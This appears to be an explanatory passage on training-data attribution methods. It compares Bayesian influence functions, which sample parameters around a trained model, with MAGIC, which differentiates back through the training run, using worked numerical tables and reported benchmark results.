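A curvature matrix isn't the only way to find out how examples affect one another near the final parameters. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, instead draw many parameter vectors from around the trained model. The probability density of a vector θ is proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ L(zⱼ; θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²),

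where θˢ are the trained parameters and γ controls how close the samples stay to them. The score is a covariance over these samples:

score(z, zᵢ) = −Cov(L(zᵢ; θ), f(z; θ)).

It is positive if parameters that lower the loss on zᵢ also tend to raise the margin of z.

For a quadratic training loss with its minimum at θˢ, the samples follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance (H + γI)⁻¹. Replacing the example's loss and the test margin with their linear approximations gives the damped influence function, with γ as the damping term. When the loss isn't quadratic, the covariance also includes effects the influence function leaves out.

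These effects are easy to see in the two-group example with γ = 0. Let m be the number of examples with the same group and label as zᵢ, including zᵢ. The influence function has size 1/m and the exact effect has size log(m/(m − 1)). The covariance also has a closed form, 1/m² + 1/(m + 1)² + 1/(m + 2)² + …, which gives:

| Removed example | Exact effect | Newton step | Influence function | Bayesian influence function |
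|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, label +1 | +0.154 | +0.159 | +0.143 | +0.154 |
| A, label −1 | −0.405 | −0.370 | −0.333 | −0.395 |
| B, label +1 | +0.057 | +0.058 | +0.056 | +0.057 |
| B, label −1 | −0.693 | −0.526 | −0.500 | −0.645 |

The Bayesian scores are the most accurate in every row, but this is partly a coincidence, because they estimate the change in the average margin over the samples, not the change in the margin at the optimum. Removing a negative from group B would change that average by exactly −1, so the score of −0.645 underestimates the size of that change by about a third.

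In a network, the samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. Each sample requires a forward pass over all the training and test examples being compared. The method doesn't decompose any large matrices, so it suits big models with few test examples, or attribution between individual tokens. EK-FAC is more efficient with many test examples because all of them share one fitted matrix.

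For an Inception-v1 image classifier, Kreer and colleagues found that their method and EK-FAC picked similar or even identical training images. They report that in retraining experiments their method matched EK-FAC and often did better. Their method's accuracy depends on how well the noisy steps explore the region around the trained model, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network. Since all the samples come from around one final checkpoint, the scores contain no information about the training path that led to it.

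### Differentiating through training

MAGIC uses the whole path. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of each training example, by working backwards through every update. For plain gradient descent, the computation runs as follows:

1. Set v to the gradient of the output at the end of training.
2. Go to the preceding step t and add ηₜ vᵀgₜ(zᵢ)(1 − pₜ,ᵢ) to the score of each example in its batch.
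3. Replace v with (I − ηₜHₜ)v.
4. Repeat the second and third steps back to the start of training.

The algorithm doesn't invert or store a curvature matrix, because each update needs only the product of the Hessian with v. For Adam, the backward pass also includes the optimizer's running averages. The algorithm stores about log T of the T intermediate states and recomputes the rest, which takes about T log T extra training steps.

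The result is still a derivative, not the effect of removing an example completely. In the two-group example, this derivative converges to the influence function.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the random seed held fixed, so every retraining had the same starting point and data order. They removed a random 1% of the data and predicted the loss on individual test examples. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Ilyas and Engstrom do not state how many checkpoints these baselines used.

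MAGIC also predicts the effect of a removal by adding up first-order scores. So at least when only 1% of the data is missing, most of the other methods' error must come from how they estimate the derivative, rather than from assuming that examples act independently or from using a derivative in place of a full removal.

One part of that error affects every method that uses only the final model. Take two training examples with the same gradient feature, in a direction with curvature 0.01, and three segments of training with ηK = 10 in each. The model learns the first example quickly, so its factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.01. For the second example, the factor stays at 0.1 throughout. With these numbers, the segment formula gives contributions of 4.85 and 2.59, while an undamped influence function at the end gives 1 and 10:

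| Example | 1 − p in the three segments | Effect through training | Final-model influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned quickly | 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 | 4.85 | 1.0 |
| Never learned well | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.59 | 10.0 |

The final-model estimate reverses the order, and no curvature matrix, damped or not, can correct this. The two examples have the same feature, so any matrix would multiply both scores by the same number. TRAK recovers some of the missing information by averaging 1 − p over networks trained on random halves of the training set.

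The problem disappears in steep directions, because later training erases early contributions. Final-model methods should therefore work best when training has converged in the directions that matter for the output.

The missing path accounts for only part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96, because an inaccurate inverse also contributes. The ensemble with ASTRA's more accurate inverse did far better than EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 without using earlier checkpoints. That test was different, but it shows that final-model methods can do much better than the baselines in the MAGIC comparison.

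The fixed seed also favours MAGIC. How a network responds to the removal of training data depends partly on its starting point and data order, which MAGIC follows exactly. An average over other networks, as in TRAK, can't predict that part of the response. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would also predict a learning algorithm's average behaviour, but this would take many times the computation.

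Its scores also can't be compared directly with the TRAK paper's LDS of 0.271, which came from removing half the data. MAGIC's accuracy already declined when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20%, because the output no longer changed in proportion to the weights of the examples.

MAGIC also requires that training respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard training procedures often don't. Making them smooth can require changing the architecture or optimizer. Another option is to treat the network after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the scores omit the influence of the data used in those steps. Lee and colleagues found that long runs remain difficult.

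For one CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, three to five times as long as training the network. The time grows in proportion to the number of test examples, because each needs its own backward pass. Scoring the 2,000 test images that Park and colleagues used for the LDS would take about three weeks on the same GPU, compared with about 20 minutes for TRAK with 20 networks.
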